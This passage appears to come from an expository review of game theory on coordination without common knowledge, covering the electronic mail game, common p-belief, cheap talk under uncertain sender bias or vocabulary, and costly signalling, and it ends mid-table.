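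If A were ordered to attack on sending the message and B on receiving it, A would be alone for at most a second. A would still rather wait, because during that second there is an even chance that B has not started, which makes A's expected payoff ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. So if B plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message, A wants to attack y + 1 seconds after sending it. If A plans to attack x seconds after sending it, B wants to wait until x seconds after receiving it, when he can be sure that A has started. Both plans can be best replies only if x = y + 1 and y = x, which is impossible, so in the only equilibrium neither general ever attacks.

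### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which players have many levels of mutual knowledge and still cannot coordinate. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, uses a slightly simpler version. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only A finds out which. The generals' payoffs are as follows:

| Enemy | Both attack | One attacks alone | Neither attacks |
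|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 each | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| Strong | −2 each | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 0 each |

If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically sends an email to B's. B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has, say, a 1% chance of being lost, and the generals cannot interfere with the exchange. When it stops, each general sees only how many messages his own computer has sent, and decides whether to attack.

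On average the computers send 100 messages, of which 99 arrive. Each delivery adds a level of mutual knowledge that the enemy is weak, so the generals typically have about 99 levels. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium. In the mail game, however, neither general attacks, however many messages arrive:

1. If the enemy is strong, A stays in camp, because attacking would cost him 2 whatever B did.
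2. If B has received nothing, either the enemy is strong or A's first message went astray. The probability that the enemy is strong is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so B stays in camp.
3. Suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either his message went astray, which had a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the reply went astray, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. The probability that his own message went astray is therefore 1/1.99, or about 0.503, and in that case B stays in camp. Even if B were certain to attack otherwise, A could expect only 0.497 − 2 × 0.503, or about −0.51, from attacking. He stays in camp.
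4. Suppose B has received one message, and his confirmation has gone unanswered. The probability that the confirmation went astray is again 1/1.99, and in that case A stays in camp by step 3. So B does too.

The same calculation applies to every later message. A more reliable network would not help. As the loss rate falls towards zero, the probability that the last message was lost falls towards one half but stays above it, and a general should attack only if he thinks the probability that the other will attack is at least 2/3.

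In the flood game, the official could respond to a doubt by moving her cutoff slightly, but a general must either attack or stay in camp. He stays if there is about an even chance that the other general will, so the doubt does not shrink as it passes to the next level.

### Doubts that nobody could detect

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proves that the mail game is an instance of a very general result about rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, where that belief allows only actions that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on. If it is common knowledge that the enemy is weak, attacking and staying in camp are both rationalizable.

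According to the theorem, we can take any rationalizable action and change the player's beliefs very slightly so that it becomes the only rationalizable one. The new beliefs are almost the same as the old ones up to a level as high as we like. A general who has received many messages in the mail game has beliefs very close to common knowledge in this sense, and his only rationalizable action is to stay in camp. But with other beliefs that are just as close, his only rationalizable action is to attack. Those beliefs might start from a remote possibility that the enemy is so weak that a general should attack even alone.

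This is a problem for anyone who uses an extra principle to choose between equilibria. If a theorist argues that the generals will attack because both do better that way, the prediction depends on levels of belief that no observer could check. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that only predictions that hold for every rationalizable strategy are robust to such small errors, and a theorist could make these without the extra principle.

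The theorem assumes that the set of possible payoffs is very rich. Penta (2013) describes this as relaxing essentially all common knowledge assumptions about payoffs, and argues that it makes the test of robustness needlessly demanding in many settings. Cheap talk is one such setting. If we relaxed every assumption about payoffs, the official might gain directly from writing "high" whatever the minister then did, so her talk would no longer be cheap.

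### Nearly certain at every level

Now suppose the computers send no confirmations. If the enemy is weak, A's computer sends only one message. If it arrives, B is certain that the enemy is weak. A can't tell whether it has arrived, but he believes with probability 0.99 that it has. If B attacks whenever he receives the message, A is better off attacking whenever the enemy is weak, and B is better off joining him.

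People p-believe something if they give it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on at every level. Like common knowledge, common p-belief has a finite test. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes it. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens.

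Here the p-evident event is the arrival of the message. Whenever it arrives, A assigns its arrival a probability of 0.99 and B is certain of it, so the enemy's weakness is common 0.99-belief. The probability stays at least 0.99 at every level, rather than falling to 0.99¹⁰ at the tenth, because every level holds whenever the message arrives.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed that common p-belief is the right kind of closeness for equilibrium. Their theorem concerns strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse by changing their action. If a game with finitely many players and actions has a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, then for some p below 1 it also has an equilibrium in which the players choose those same actions whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. In the proof, as Oyama (2015) sets it out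 in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, each player plays their part whenever they give a probability of at least p to the payoffs being common p-belief. A player who believes this also gives a probability of at least p to the others' playing their parts. Playing one's own part is then the best reply if p is close enough to 1, and in the generals' case 2/3 is close enough.

The mail game never reaches this threshold. For any p of 1/2 or more, both generals assign a probability of at least p to the enemy being weak only if B has received a message. A is that confident that B has received it only if he gets a reply, since without one he puts the probability at 0.497. B is that confident that A got the reply only if he hears from A again, and so on. After 99 deliveries the generals have 99 levels of mutual knowledge, but they cannot attack, because one of them assigns a probability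 of only 0.497 to their having all 99. With a single unconfirmed message they have only one level of mutual knowledge, but they can attack, because they assign a probability of at least 0.99 to every level above it.

Better information can make coordination harder. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) compares two people who learn nothing about a very likely event with two who receive information about it like that in the mail game. The event is common p-belief, for a high p, only between the two who learn nothing.

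Generals who could design their own system would leave out the confirmations, but people often can't choose how they get their information. Morris and Shin point to work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which two players each receive a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. This ordinary uncertainty has the same consequences as the chain of emails.

The exact form of the definition matters too. Morris distinguishes common p-belief from iterated p-belief, which requires only that she believes that he believes that she believes, and so on, each with a probability of at least p. In his example, six states are equally likely and a fact φ is true in states 1, 2 and 3. Her partition is {1,2}, {3}, {4}, {5,6} and his is {1,3,4}, {2,5,6}. With p = 0.6, φ is iterated p-belief in state 3. But both believe φ only in states 1 and 3, and in state 1 she gives those two states a combined probability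 of only 1/2. So both believe that both believe φ only in state 3. He gives state 3 a probability of only 1/3 when it occurs, so φ is not common p-belief there.

An event can be iterated p-belief without being common p-belief, because someone can give a probability of 0.6 to each of two things without giving 0.6 to both together. Morris describes a case in which an event is very likely to be iterated 0.999-belief but is never common 0.501-belief, though his construction needs about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states.

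### Shared losses and finer choices

The generals in the mail game have partly conflicting interests. If one attacks alone, the one who stayed in camp loses nothing. Morris and Shin change the payoffs so that both lose 2 when the enemy is weak and only one general attacks. Staying in camp is now risky too, and a general should attack if he thinks the other will attack with probability at least 2/5.

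The chain of doubts then breaks at step 3. If A has sent one message and received no reply, he believes with probability 0.497 that B received it, which is more than 2/5. There is an equilibrium in which A attacks whenever the enemy is weak and B attacks whenever he has received at least one message, even though the computers still send their confirmations. More generally, Morris and Shin report that if the generals share a prior probability of 1 − δ that the enemy is weak, there is an equilibrium in which they attack together with probability at least 1 − 3δ, whatever messages they exchange. If the enemy is weak 99% of the time, they attack together at least 97% of the time.

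Shared interests are not enough when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a case Monderer and Samet's theorem does not cover. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the generals meet every weekend in peacetime on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet, and each picks the point where he expects the other to be. One can see the weather and the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time, so the weather is always common 0.99-belief.

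Suppose the general with the forecast plans to go to one of two points, a distance d apart, depending on the forecast. The other general allows for a 1% chance that the forecast is wrong, so he moves his own two points slightly towards the middle, leaving them 0.98d apart. By the same reasoning, the first general wants his points to be 0.98 times as far apart as the second's. Both conditions can hold only if both distances are zero, so in equilibrium they meet at the same place whatever the weather. If they could go only to the bar or the restaurant, they could still choose between them according to the weather.

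The minister also chooses from a continuous range, but he wants his spending to match the flood risk, not just what the official expects of him. Doubts fade in the flood game because the risk anchors both players' choices, whereas the generals on the street have no such anchor. Even there, each round of reasoning removes only 2% of the distance, so more than 80% of it would remain if the generals stopped after ten rounds.

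Morris and Shin suggest that this may explain why conventions tend to be simple, and why no language has a sentence that means one thing on weekdays and another at weekends. The explanation works better for conventions that would depend on private information, such as each guest's reading of the thermometer, than for ones that would depend on the day of the week, which is public.

### Does probability solve the generals' problem?

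These results might suggest that common knowledge was never very important. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so anyone who has the slightest doubt that the others were listening does not have common knowledge. Nobody is ever entirely free of such doubts, so nobody ever has it. Yet the generals seem to manage well without it. Suppose A sends the message "I will attack at noon", with a 1% chance of loss, and then attacks at noon. If the payoffs are 1 for a joint attack, −2 for attacking alone and 0 for staying in camp, his expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, almost the 1 he would get with a perfect messenger.

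The first part of this argument, like Lederman's, depends on a strict standard for knowledge. It does not affect common knowledge in Lewis's sense, which requires only reasons to believe.

The figure of 0.97 is correct and consistent with Halpern and Moses's theorem, which rules out only a guaranteed joint attack. Halpern and Moses remark that a protocol that works with high probability is straightforward, and leave the details to the reader. Morris and Shin explain that computer scientists usually want a protocol to meet a minimum standard in every case, rather than do best on average. Whether 99% is good enough depends on the stakes. If attacking alone meant a loss of 100 instead of 2, A's expected payoff from attacking would be 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, and A would do better to stay in camp.

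The calculation also assumes that B will attack when he receives the message. He does so in one equilibrium, but there is another in which A never attacks and B ignores whatever he hears. A's message gives B a good reason to expect the first, at least if A would share the loss from a failed attack and so has no motive to mislead him.

More seriously, with the same probabilities and payoffs, the generals never attack once their computers confirm each message automatically. A general who could commit in advance to attacking whenever the enemy was weak would avoid this outcome. Without that commitment, A has second thoughts when no confirmation arrives, B anticipates them, and the induction begins. So a high probability of delivery solves the problem only if it also makes the relevant facts common p-belief for a high enough p, which depends on what else the generals observe.

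### Generals who reason only a few steps

It is hard to believe that two real generals would stay in camp after 99 confirmations. Rubinstein did not believe it either, and suggested that the paradox arises because "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning". Each step of the induction assumes that the other general has followed all the earlier steps.

Strzalecki turned this suggestion into a model with limited depth of reasoning. Level-0 generals correspond to the naive minister in the earlier example, and in the simplest case they always attack. Generals at every higher level choose a best reply, each believing that the other is at a lower level. At level 1, A attacks unless the enemy is strong, and B attacks unless he has received no messages. At level 2, A has a harder decision if his first message goes unanswered. If the message was lost, a level-0 B will attack anyway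 but a level-1 B will not, so A's choice depends on which level he expects B to be.

If every general believes the other is exactly one level below him, the doubts build as they do in Rubinstein's argument, but they stop after a number of messages that depends on the general's level. At level 100, for example, A attacks only after about 50 messages. No single number of messages is enough for generals at every level.

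The result changes if generals at high levels think that many others are well below them. A general in A's position assigns probability 0.503 to the worse case, that the last message was lost. If he thinks that a fraction κ of his possible opponents would then stay in camp, his chance of attacking alone is 0.503κ. He attacks if this is below 1/3, so κ must be below about 0.663. Strzalecki proves that there is an equilibrium in which some fixed number of messages is enough for everyone if generals at ever higher levels do not keep placing more than this fraction of their belief on opponents close to their own level. This remains true if just under a third of the generals can reason without limit and know how common such generals are.

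So coordination is restored because the generals believe others are limited, and this belief has the same effect on a general with no limits of his own. The generals' limits alone are not enough. The result also depends on how level-0 generals behave. It holds even if they attack only after some large number of messages, but if they never attack, nobody at any higher level does either.

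## Cheap talk and signalling when the sender's interests or language are not common knowledge

In signalling and cheap talk, doubts are often about what the sender wants, which words she can use, or what her signal cost her. The harm these doubts do depends on how many levels of beliefs about beliefs they reach and on how precisely the players are trying to communicate.

### A private bias with known odds

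Suppose only the official knows her bias, but the probability of each bias is common knowledge, so there is no uncertainty about what the public believes about her bias. Even then, the official cannot report the exact risk in equilibrium, because a biased official would exaggerate.

In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied this problem with financial analysts and investors. They found that any doubt about an analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible, and that broad categories like those in brokers' ratings arise in equilibrium. An analyst whose interests match the investors' can credibly convey bad news under certain conditions, but never good news.

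A version of the flood game shows why. Suppose there is a 1/5 chance that the official has a bias of 1 and wants maximum spending whatever the risk. Otherwise her bias is 0. In one equilibrium, an unbiased official reports the exact risk if it is at most 0.691, and the minister believes her because a biased official would never give so low a figure. If the risk is higher, she can only say "high", as a biased official always does. The average risk when the minister hears "high" is 0.691, so he spends that amount whether the true risk is 0.70 or 0.95. If the chance of bias rises to 1/2, the highest risk that an unbiased official can report exactly falls to 0.586.

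Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, found an equilibrium with a similar pattern. Investors react more to bad news than to good news, and the difference is larger when they are more suspicious of the analyst. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions.

In the example with the ceiling, learning the official's bias before she reports would cut the minister's expected loss from about 0.032 to 0.017. Disclosure can also make both of them worse off. Suppose her bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. If the minister knows which, only babbling is possible, and his expected loss is 0.083. If he doesn't know, there is an equilibrium with two words, "low" and "high". An official who wants more spending says "high" when the risk is above 0.2, and one who wants less says it only when the risk is above 0.8. The minister spends 0.34 after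 "low" and 0.66 after "high". His expected loss is then 0.058 instead of 0.083, and the official's is 0.090 instead of 0.173.

Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many situations both parties do better if the expert's bias stays hidden. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes another drawback of disclosure, which arises when the expert may have no information. A decision-maker who knows that the expert is biased upwards suspects that his silence means the state is low, so she acts on a false suspicion when he is silent only because he knows nothing.

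### When only a bound on the bias is common knowledge

*Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication* (Miura and Yamashita, 2018) drops the assumption that the odds of the sender being sincere are common knowledge. In its opening example, a reference letter calls a job candidate "very good". An employer who thinks the referee is sincere may hire the candidate, while one who suspects exaggeration may not. Miura and Yamashita call this divergent interpretation. Referees can also disagree about how employers will react, which is divergent prediction. A sincere referee who expects employers to discount praise may write "extremely good" when she means "very good".

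Each problem makes the other worse. When some referees inflate their praise because they expect employers to discount it, employers have more reason to disagree about what the praise means, and referees then have more reason to disagree about how employers will read it.

An equilibrium has divergent interpretation if two types of receiver draw different conclusions about the state and the bias from the same message. It has divergent prediction if two types of sender expect different responses to the same message. In both cases, some sender must actually use the message.

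Miura and Yamashita use the same payoffs as the flood game, but let the state, the message and the action be any real number. Only the bound |b| ≤ ε on the bias b is common knowledge. This could happen if both players had good statistical estimates of the bias and knew this about each other, but their estimates differed slightly.

They then consider equilibria with the natural property that the official reports the exact state, and the minister believes her, whenever the players commonly believe that the bias is zero. "Commonly believe" here means common p-belief with p = 1.

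They prove (Theorem 1) that for every ε > 0 there is a type space in which an equilibrium with this property exists and, in every such equilibrium, every action can occur in every state. That is, A(θ), the set of actions that some pair of types would produce in state θ, is the whole real line for every θ.

### How small shifts add up

The proof builds a chain of types. At level 0, the players commonly believe that the bias is zero. An official at level 1 may be biased, but is certain that the minister is at level 0. A minister at level 1 is certain that he faces a particular kind of level-1 official, and so on. The table shows the case where ε is 0.01 and every bias above level 0 is as large as possible.

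| Level | Official's report when the risk is θ | Minister's spending after a report of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ | m |
| 1 | θ + 0.01 | m − 0.01 |
| 2 | θ + 0.02 | m − 0.02 |
| 3 | θ + 0.03 | m − 0.03 |
| 40 | θ + 0.40 | m − 0.40 |

The official at level 2 expects the minister to subtract 0.01, so she adds 0.01 to offset this and another 0.01 for her own bias. The minister at level 2 expects this and subtracts 0.02. In general, if a minister at level k subtracts δ, an official with bias b who expects to face him adds b + δ, and a minister who expects to face her subtracts b + δ. The bias at each level can be anything from −ε to ε, so the discount at level k can be anything from −kε to kε, and every possible discount is used by a minister at some level.

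The players misunderstand each other when they meet a type they did not expect. If an official at level 0 reports a risk of 0.60 to the minister at level 40, the minister spends 0.20, although both are certain that the official's bias is at most 0.01. This differs from babbling because each minister still raises his spending by the full amount of any increase in the report.

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, discussed earlier, allows beliefs at some distant level to be very far from the truth. Here the bound on the bias is common knowledge, so beliefs at every level stay close to the truth. Miura and Yamashita point out that two people who only want to make the same choice could still coordinate under the same restriction.

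Doubts persist here, unlike in the two-box version of the flood game, because the minister interprets an exact figure by subtracting all the exaggeration he expects from the official, and each level can add a new bias.

When the form has two boxes, the minister spends the average risk between the official's cutoff and one end of the scale. Suppose an official with bias b expects him to spend s less than usual whichever box she ticks. She lowers her cutoff by s + b. A minister who expects this lowers his spending by only half as much, because the ends of the scale are fixed. If we apply Miura and Yamashita's chain to this form, his spending never moves by more than ε, however many levels we add.

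A coarser language can therefore keep working under doubts that would make a more exact one fail. But with no bias, the minister's expected loss is 0.021 with two boxes and zero with exact reports. Miura and Yamashita leave open whether less informative equilibria are generally more robust to such doubts. They say that a slightly weaker version of their theorem holds when states and actions are bounded. They also extend it beyond squared losses, provided that, whatever the official's bias, every action is ideal for her in some state.

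### How likely are the large errors?

Theorem 1 shows that extreme actions are possible, but not how likely they are. The types in the chain have systematically mistaken beliefs about each other and share no common prior from which to calculate how often an official at level 0 meets a minister at level 40.

Miura and Yamashita therefore constructed a second example with a common prior. When ε is 0.1, the official is unbiased with probability 0.1, and otherwise her bias is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The minister nearly always knows her bias. But with probability 0.001, she is biased and he is 99% sure she is unbiased.

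In one equilibrium, an official with a bias of 0.05 adds 45 to the true figure, θ. A minister who knows her bias subtracts 45 and spends θ. The official thinks there is a 1 in 900 chance that the minister does not know her bias, in which case he believes her figure and spends 45 too much. On average he overspends by 45/900, or 0.05, which equals her bias. She cannot do better by exaggerating less, because the informed minister would still subtract 45 and so spend less than θ.

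The minister learns the true state 99.9% of the time, but his errors can be as large as 90. His expected loss is (1 − ε)²/3ε, which is 2.7 here. As ε falls towards zero, misunderstandings become rarer but so much larger that his expected loss grows without limit.

Miura and Yamashita call this only a suggestive exercise. It treats every real number as an equally likely state, which no probability distribution can do, and it shows only that one equilibrium with these features is bad. The size of the loss also depends on errors having no upper limit. If errors could not exceed 1, as in the flood game, a misunderstanding with a probability of 0.001 would add at most 0.001 to the expected loss.

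### Why both kinds of divergence matter

Large misunderstandings require both divergent interpretation and divergent prediction. Miura and Yamashita prove that if an equilibrium lacks either one, the set of possible actions in each state is bounded. This result assumes a proper prior over the states and leaves out redundant messages. Under further conditions on the prior, the set's average width shrinks towards zero as ε does, if we ignore extreme states with a very small total probability.

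If all officials expect the same responses, they have no reason to base their reports on what they think the minister believes. An official's report then depends only on θ + b, the spending she wants. Since b is at most ε, θ + b is always close to the true state. If instead all ministers interpret each message the same way, they all respond the same way, so officials have no reason to disagree about what response to expect.

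This is why the models with known odds avoid large misunderstandings. Miura and Yamashita prove that neither divergence can arise if the players share a prior over the state and the bias and have no other information about either. The minister may be badly informed about the official, but she knows how he will interpret her.

In a 2015 paper, Pei also studied higher-order doubts about the sender's bias, but allowed only two values, zero and infinity. A sender with an infinite bias always wants a higher action, like the official who wanted maximum spending in the example with the ceiling. The odds were common knowledge in that example, but Pei allowed doubts about them. With only these two values, Pei's model doesn't cover doubts about a small bias.

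### Doubts about which words the sender has

People can also misunderstand each other even when they want the same thing. *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* (Blume and Board, 2013) studies senders who may lack some words. In its main example, a customer enters a hardware shop that keeps most of its saws in the back. She wants a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information about saws, with equal probability. She can always say she is looking for "a saw", and may also know the term "bow saw".

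The best code with these two expressions would reserve "bow saw" for customers who want one. The clerk would bring a hacksaw to anyone who asked for "a saw", and the average payoff would be 26/3, or about 8.67.

But the clerk may not know whether this customer knows the term. He might have heard her use it before and forgotten, or he might remember while she is unsure that he does. Blume and Board build an endless chain of such doubts, each level much less likely than the last. A clerk who is unsure of her vocabulary responds to "a saw" by showing her a large selection. Customers who want a bow saw or a hacksaw then do best to say "bow saw", and the clerk brings both. In the best equilibrium, they use this second code at every higher level too, with an average payoff of 25/3 (about 8.33), so no finite number of levels of knowledge restores the better code.

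This loss matters little before anyone knows which situation they will be in, because situations with many levels of knowledge are so unlikely. If such situations are likely, the players can use the better code in almost all of them. Blume and Board prove more generally that, when players share interests, the expected payoff in the best equilibrium approaches what it would be if the sender's vocabulary were common knowledge, as the probability that the receiver correctly guesses that vocabulary approaches 1.

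The proof starts with a pair of strategies in which the sender uses the best code for the words she has and the receiver uses the best code for the words he thinks she has. The two codes differ only when he guesses wrongly, which becomes very rare. This pair may not be an equilibrium, but when interests are identical, the best possible pair is always an equilibrium and does at least as well as this one.

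The loss can be small even in a particular situation. In another of their examples, the sender has one or two words to describe a state between 0 and 1. With two words, the best cutoff between them is 0.50, but a sender at the highest level of knowledge in the example uses about 0.51. If the receiver is also at his highest level, this raises their expected loss by about 0.1%. Miura and Yamashita report that a 2018 paper by Blume similarly found that sufficiently small doubts about language have a negligible effect when interests are shared.

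Suzuki (2023), in *Endogenous Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication*, found that some misunderstanding can be efficient. In this model the sender always has a precise message available, but it may take more effort to send than a shorter one. If Ken lives in the United States, she may say "Ken has an MD" and expect the listener to infer that he also speaks English. If he lives in Japan, she may use the same words to mean that he doesn't. A listener who doesn't know where Ken lives may draw the wrong conclusion.

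The sender takes this risk only if the listener is likely enough to know the context. If the sender and listener share too little context, or if all messages cost the same, there are no misunderstandings in the efficient equilibria that the sender prefers. Making the context harder to share can therefore make communication clearer.

### When doubts about words destroy communication

Blume and Board's reassuring result does not extend to players whose interests conflict. In their example, the sender knows whether conditions are good or bad, which are equally likely. She sends one of two messages, and then both players act at the same time. If we think of the actions as investing or holding back, the payoffs are as follows:

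| Conditions | Both invest | Only the sender invests | Only the receiver invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 each | Sender −10, receiver 2 | Sender 2, receiver −10 | 1 each |
| Bad | −10 each | Sender −10, receiver −9 | Sender −9, receiver −10 | 1 each |

If it is common knowledge that the sender has both words, there is an equilibrium in which she says "good" or "bad" truthfully and both invest when conditions are good. Now suppose there is a chance that she has only one of the words, and that the players' doubts about this form a chain in which each further step is less likely than the last. Then neither ever invests:

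1. A receiver who is unsure of the sender's vocabulary must allow that she said "good" because she had no other word. He can be at most 2/3 sure that conditions are good, but he needs to be at least 11/12 sure that they are good and that she will invest. He holds back.
2. A sender who has both words, but thinks the receiver is probably in this position, also holds back.
3. She would still like him to invest when conditions are good, since she would get 2 instead of 1. If any word could persuade a better-informed receiver to invest, she would use it.
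4. A receiver who knows that she has both words, but thinks she is probably in the position described in step 2, therefore learns nothing from that word about whether she will invest. He holds back too, and the argument continues up the chain.

The third step depends on the conflict of interest. Blume and Board compare these payoffs with others, taken from Steiner and Stewart, in which a sender who holds back gains nothing if the receiver invests. With those payoffs, the words are useless at the lowest levels of knowledge but can work at higher ones.

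For the payoffs in the table, Blume and Board also found a necessary condition for successful communication, stated in terms of common p-belief. Suppose the sender invests only when she uses one of the two words, the encouraging one. Then both players can invest only if it is common p-belief, with p equal to 10/11, that the receiver p-believes the other word was also available to her. He must be confident that she could have used the other word, both must be confident that he is, both must be confident of that, and so on.

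### Can small doubts be both harmless and ruinous?

Blume and Board's result for shared interests is consistent with Miura and Yamashita's Theorem 1. Blume and Board average over all situations before the players learn which one they are in, while the theorem lists every action that some pair of types could produce, however unlikely that pair is. The saw shop illustrates both, since the loss at high levels of knowledge never disappears there but adds almost nothing to the average.

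In Miura and Yamashita's example with a common prior, the average outcome becomes very bad only because errors can grow without limit as they become rarer. In Blume and Board's result, losses are limited, so a mistake that almost never happens barely affects the average.

They also choose equilibria differently. Blume and Board look at the best equilibrium, and their proof relies on the best pair of strategies being an equilibrium when interests are identical. With even a tiny bias, this need not hold. If every official in Miura and Yamashita's chain reported the exact risk and every minister believed her, the minister would lose nothing, but a biased official would want to exaggerate. With a bias b of 0.01, she would gain only b², or 0.0001. The large misunderstandings arise because the players respond exactly to these very small gains and to each other's expected responses.

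### Is first-order knowledge enough for costly signals?

Hoffman and Yoeli (2013) suggest in their MIT course, *Insights from Game Theory into Social Behavior*, that costly signalling avoids these difficulties. They write on one slide that in some games "first order knowledge matters, not common knowledge", and give costly signalling as the example. They reason that only the receiver moves, and that he cares about the sender's type but not about coordinating with her. They planned to present a formal version if time permitted.

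The course contrasts this with an example in which Moshe and Erez argue about who should grade the homework. According to the slides, Moshe can change who does it with an open apology but not with a hint, because he often can't tell whether Erez has understood a hint. But by the slides' own numbers a hint can work, because both are confident enough that Erez has understood it. When Moshe can't tell, there is still about a 93% chance that Erez has understood and will refuse to grade. Moshe then expects a payoff of 0.07 from grading and −0.80 from refusing, so he grades.

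The claim about costly signalling is correct for the receiver's final decision. An employer who knows from long experience how productive graduates are can set their wages without any view about what college costs or what applicants believe. But in Spence's model the worker has to decide how long to study before she is hired, so she has to predict how employers will interpret her choice.

In the earlier example, a year of college cost an able worker 1/4 and a less able one 1/2, and employers paid 2 to workers they thought able and 1 to the rest. Suppose half of all workers are able, and it becomes common knowledge that a fifth of the less able have the same college costs as the able. If the required time in college deters only the other less able workers, one graduate in six is less able, and graduates earn about 1.83 instead of 2. As with a private bias whose odds are known, the signal becomes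 less informative but still works.

Higher-order doubts cause a different problem. Suppose everyone knows the original costs, but an able worker thinks employers believe that college costs the less able only 1/3 a year. At that cost, deterring them would take three years, so she studies for three years when two would have been enough.

If employers expect able workers to do this, they may take two years of college as a sign of low ability. An able worker who stops after two years would then earn 1 instead of 2, even though every employer knows exactly what college costs each kind of worker. An employer does not need to match her action, but he does have to interpret it as she expects.

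Miura and Yamashita report a more extreme result from a 2014 companion paper, which applies their approach to an example like Spence's. They assume that workers of different ability separate fully when the model's parameters are common knowledge. If the parameters are only nearly common knowledge, any outcome is possible in any state. This contradicts the idea that costly signals in general need only first-order knowledge.

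Recent work on signalling still begins from common knowledge. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) proposes a new way to choose between equilibria, and assumes common knowledge of the probability that a worker is able. One of its examples is the one above with different units of education. If workers separate, an able worker studies for two years and ends up with 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. If nobody studies, everyone earns 2 − p, where p is the proportion of less able workers. Both kinds of worker prefer the second equilibrium if p is below 1/2, and Zeng's criterion then selects it. If p is above 1/2, it selects separation.

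Suppose p is 0.4 and everyone knows this, but employers mistakenly think that workers believe it is 0.6. Following Zeng's criterion, an able worker skips college and expects to earn 1.6. Employers expect able workers to go to college, so they conclude that she is less able and pay her 1.

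## Why senders and receivers act as if the game were common knowledge

Ministers read an official's report, make some allowance for who wrote it and decide how much to spend, rarely asking what she thinks they believe about her motives. The official writes for a reader who will do roughly that. Both act as if the game were common knowledge, in that they choose what would be right if it were. Only some of their reasons for doing so would still hold if they learned that the game was not common knowledge.

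### Believing, accepting, feigning and modelling

Suppose someone treats it as common knowledge between the minister and the official that her bias is 1/20. This could mean any of four things:

- The minister believes it. If he then learns that she thinks he takes her for unbiased, he will read her report differently.
- He accepts it for the purposes of their conversation, as people accept the premise of a thought experiment, whatever he privately believes.
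- He feigns it, to give her a false idea of what he knows.
- An economist assumes it in a model of the two of them, and neither player has any view on the matter.

Robert Wilson is a well-known critic of the economist's version. In 1987 he remarked that the rules of trade are presumably common knowledge, but he went on to call game theory "deficient to the extent it assumes other features to be common knowledge", which Gonczarowski and Moses also quote. His example was one person's estimate of how likely another is to have particular preferences or information. By this standard, a model of the flood game can reasonably assume common knowledge that the official reports before the minister spends, but it should not assume common knowledge of the official's bias or of the odds the minister gives to each possible bias.

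Lederman, in his dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge*, explains why modellers make such assumptions anyway. The assumptions leave out untidy facts about psychology, which makes the structure of a situation easier to see, and they shorten theorems. A hundred muddy children need only a hundred levels of mutual knowledge to solve their puzzle, but a theorem about any number of children has to cover every level, and "common knowledge" is a convenient way to do that.

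Neither advantage shows that people have common knowledge. The philosopher Dan Greco has argued that if a theory of knowledge rules out common knowledge, it conflicts with the best theories in social science. Lederman considers this a fallacy, because the models are simpler in ways unrelated to what is in people's minds. He is right that a model's convenience is not evidence that people have common knowledge, but this leaves open why people who are not economists behave much as the models predict.

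### What another level of thought is worth

Thinking about a further level of beliefs takes effort, and in the flood game the effort soon stops being worthwhile. When the form has two boxes and the official's bias is 0, any mistake he makes about the minister adds the square of the resulting error in his spending to his expected loss. If he wrongly thinks she is biased, his spending is off by 0.05, which adds 0.0025. A mistake at level 3 adds about 0.0006, and one at level 5 about 0.00016. His expected loss would be about 0.021 even if he made no mistakes, so he has little reason to think beyond the first few levels.

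The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argues, in a passage that Lederman quotes, that having every level of belief would be simpler than stopping at six. Someone with six levels but not the seventh would have to represent a situation in which only the seventh fails, which he considers an absurdly subtle distinction. Lederman replies that people leave possibilities open without representing them. His own beliefs allow the number of stars to be any whole number above 100 trillion, though he has never thought about most of those numbers. A minister can lack the seventh level in the same way, by never having considered it.

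The effort of thinking explains why people stop reasoning, but not what they do next. A minister who wanted to save himself trouble could take the official's figures at face value or ignore her report, and either would be less work than finding the cutoffs of 0.133 and 0.467.

Lederman fills this gap with his own explanation, that players act out of habit. People spend their lives in situations where everyone can see the relevant facts, and they learn how others act in those situations. In an unfamiliar situation, they rely on the most similar familiar one. For the electronic mail game, that is ordinary conversation, where one confirmation is enough, so many players attack. Some players notice that the game is odd and compare it to something else, so players as a group coordinate less reliably than people who have heard an announcement together.

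The habit explanation also fits the flood game. A minister who has seen enough reports and enough floods knows what this official usually means by "middle". He can respond correctly without solving equations or having an opinion about her bias.

### Keeping to one reading of the words

Such a habit is hard for one player to abandon alone. Suppose the department has used its three words for years under a bias of 1/20. The government then fixes its budget, but the minister never hears of it. The official now wants exactly the spending the minister wants, so the expected losses in the table apply to both. With no bias, the best three-word code would divide the scale into equal thirds.

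| What happens | Official's cutoffs | Minister's spending | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
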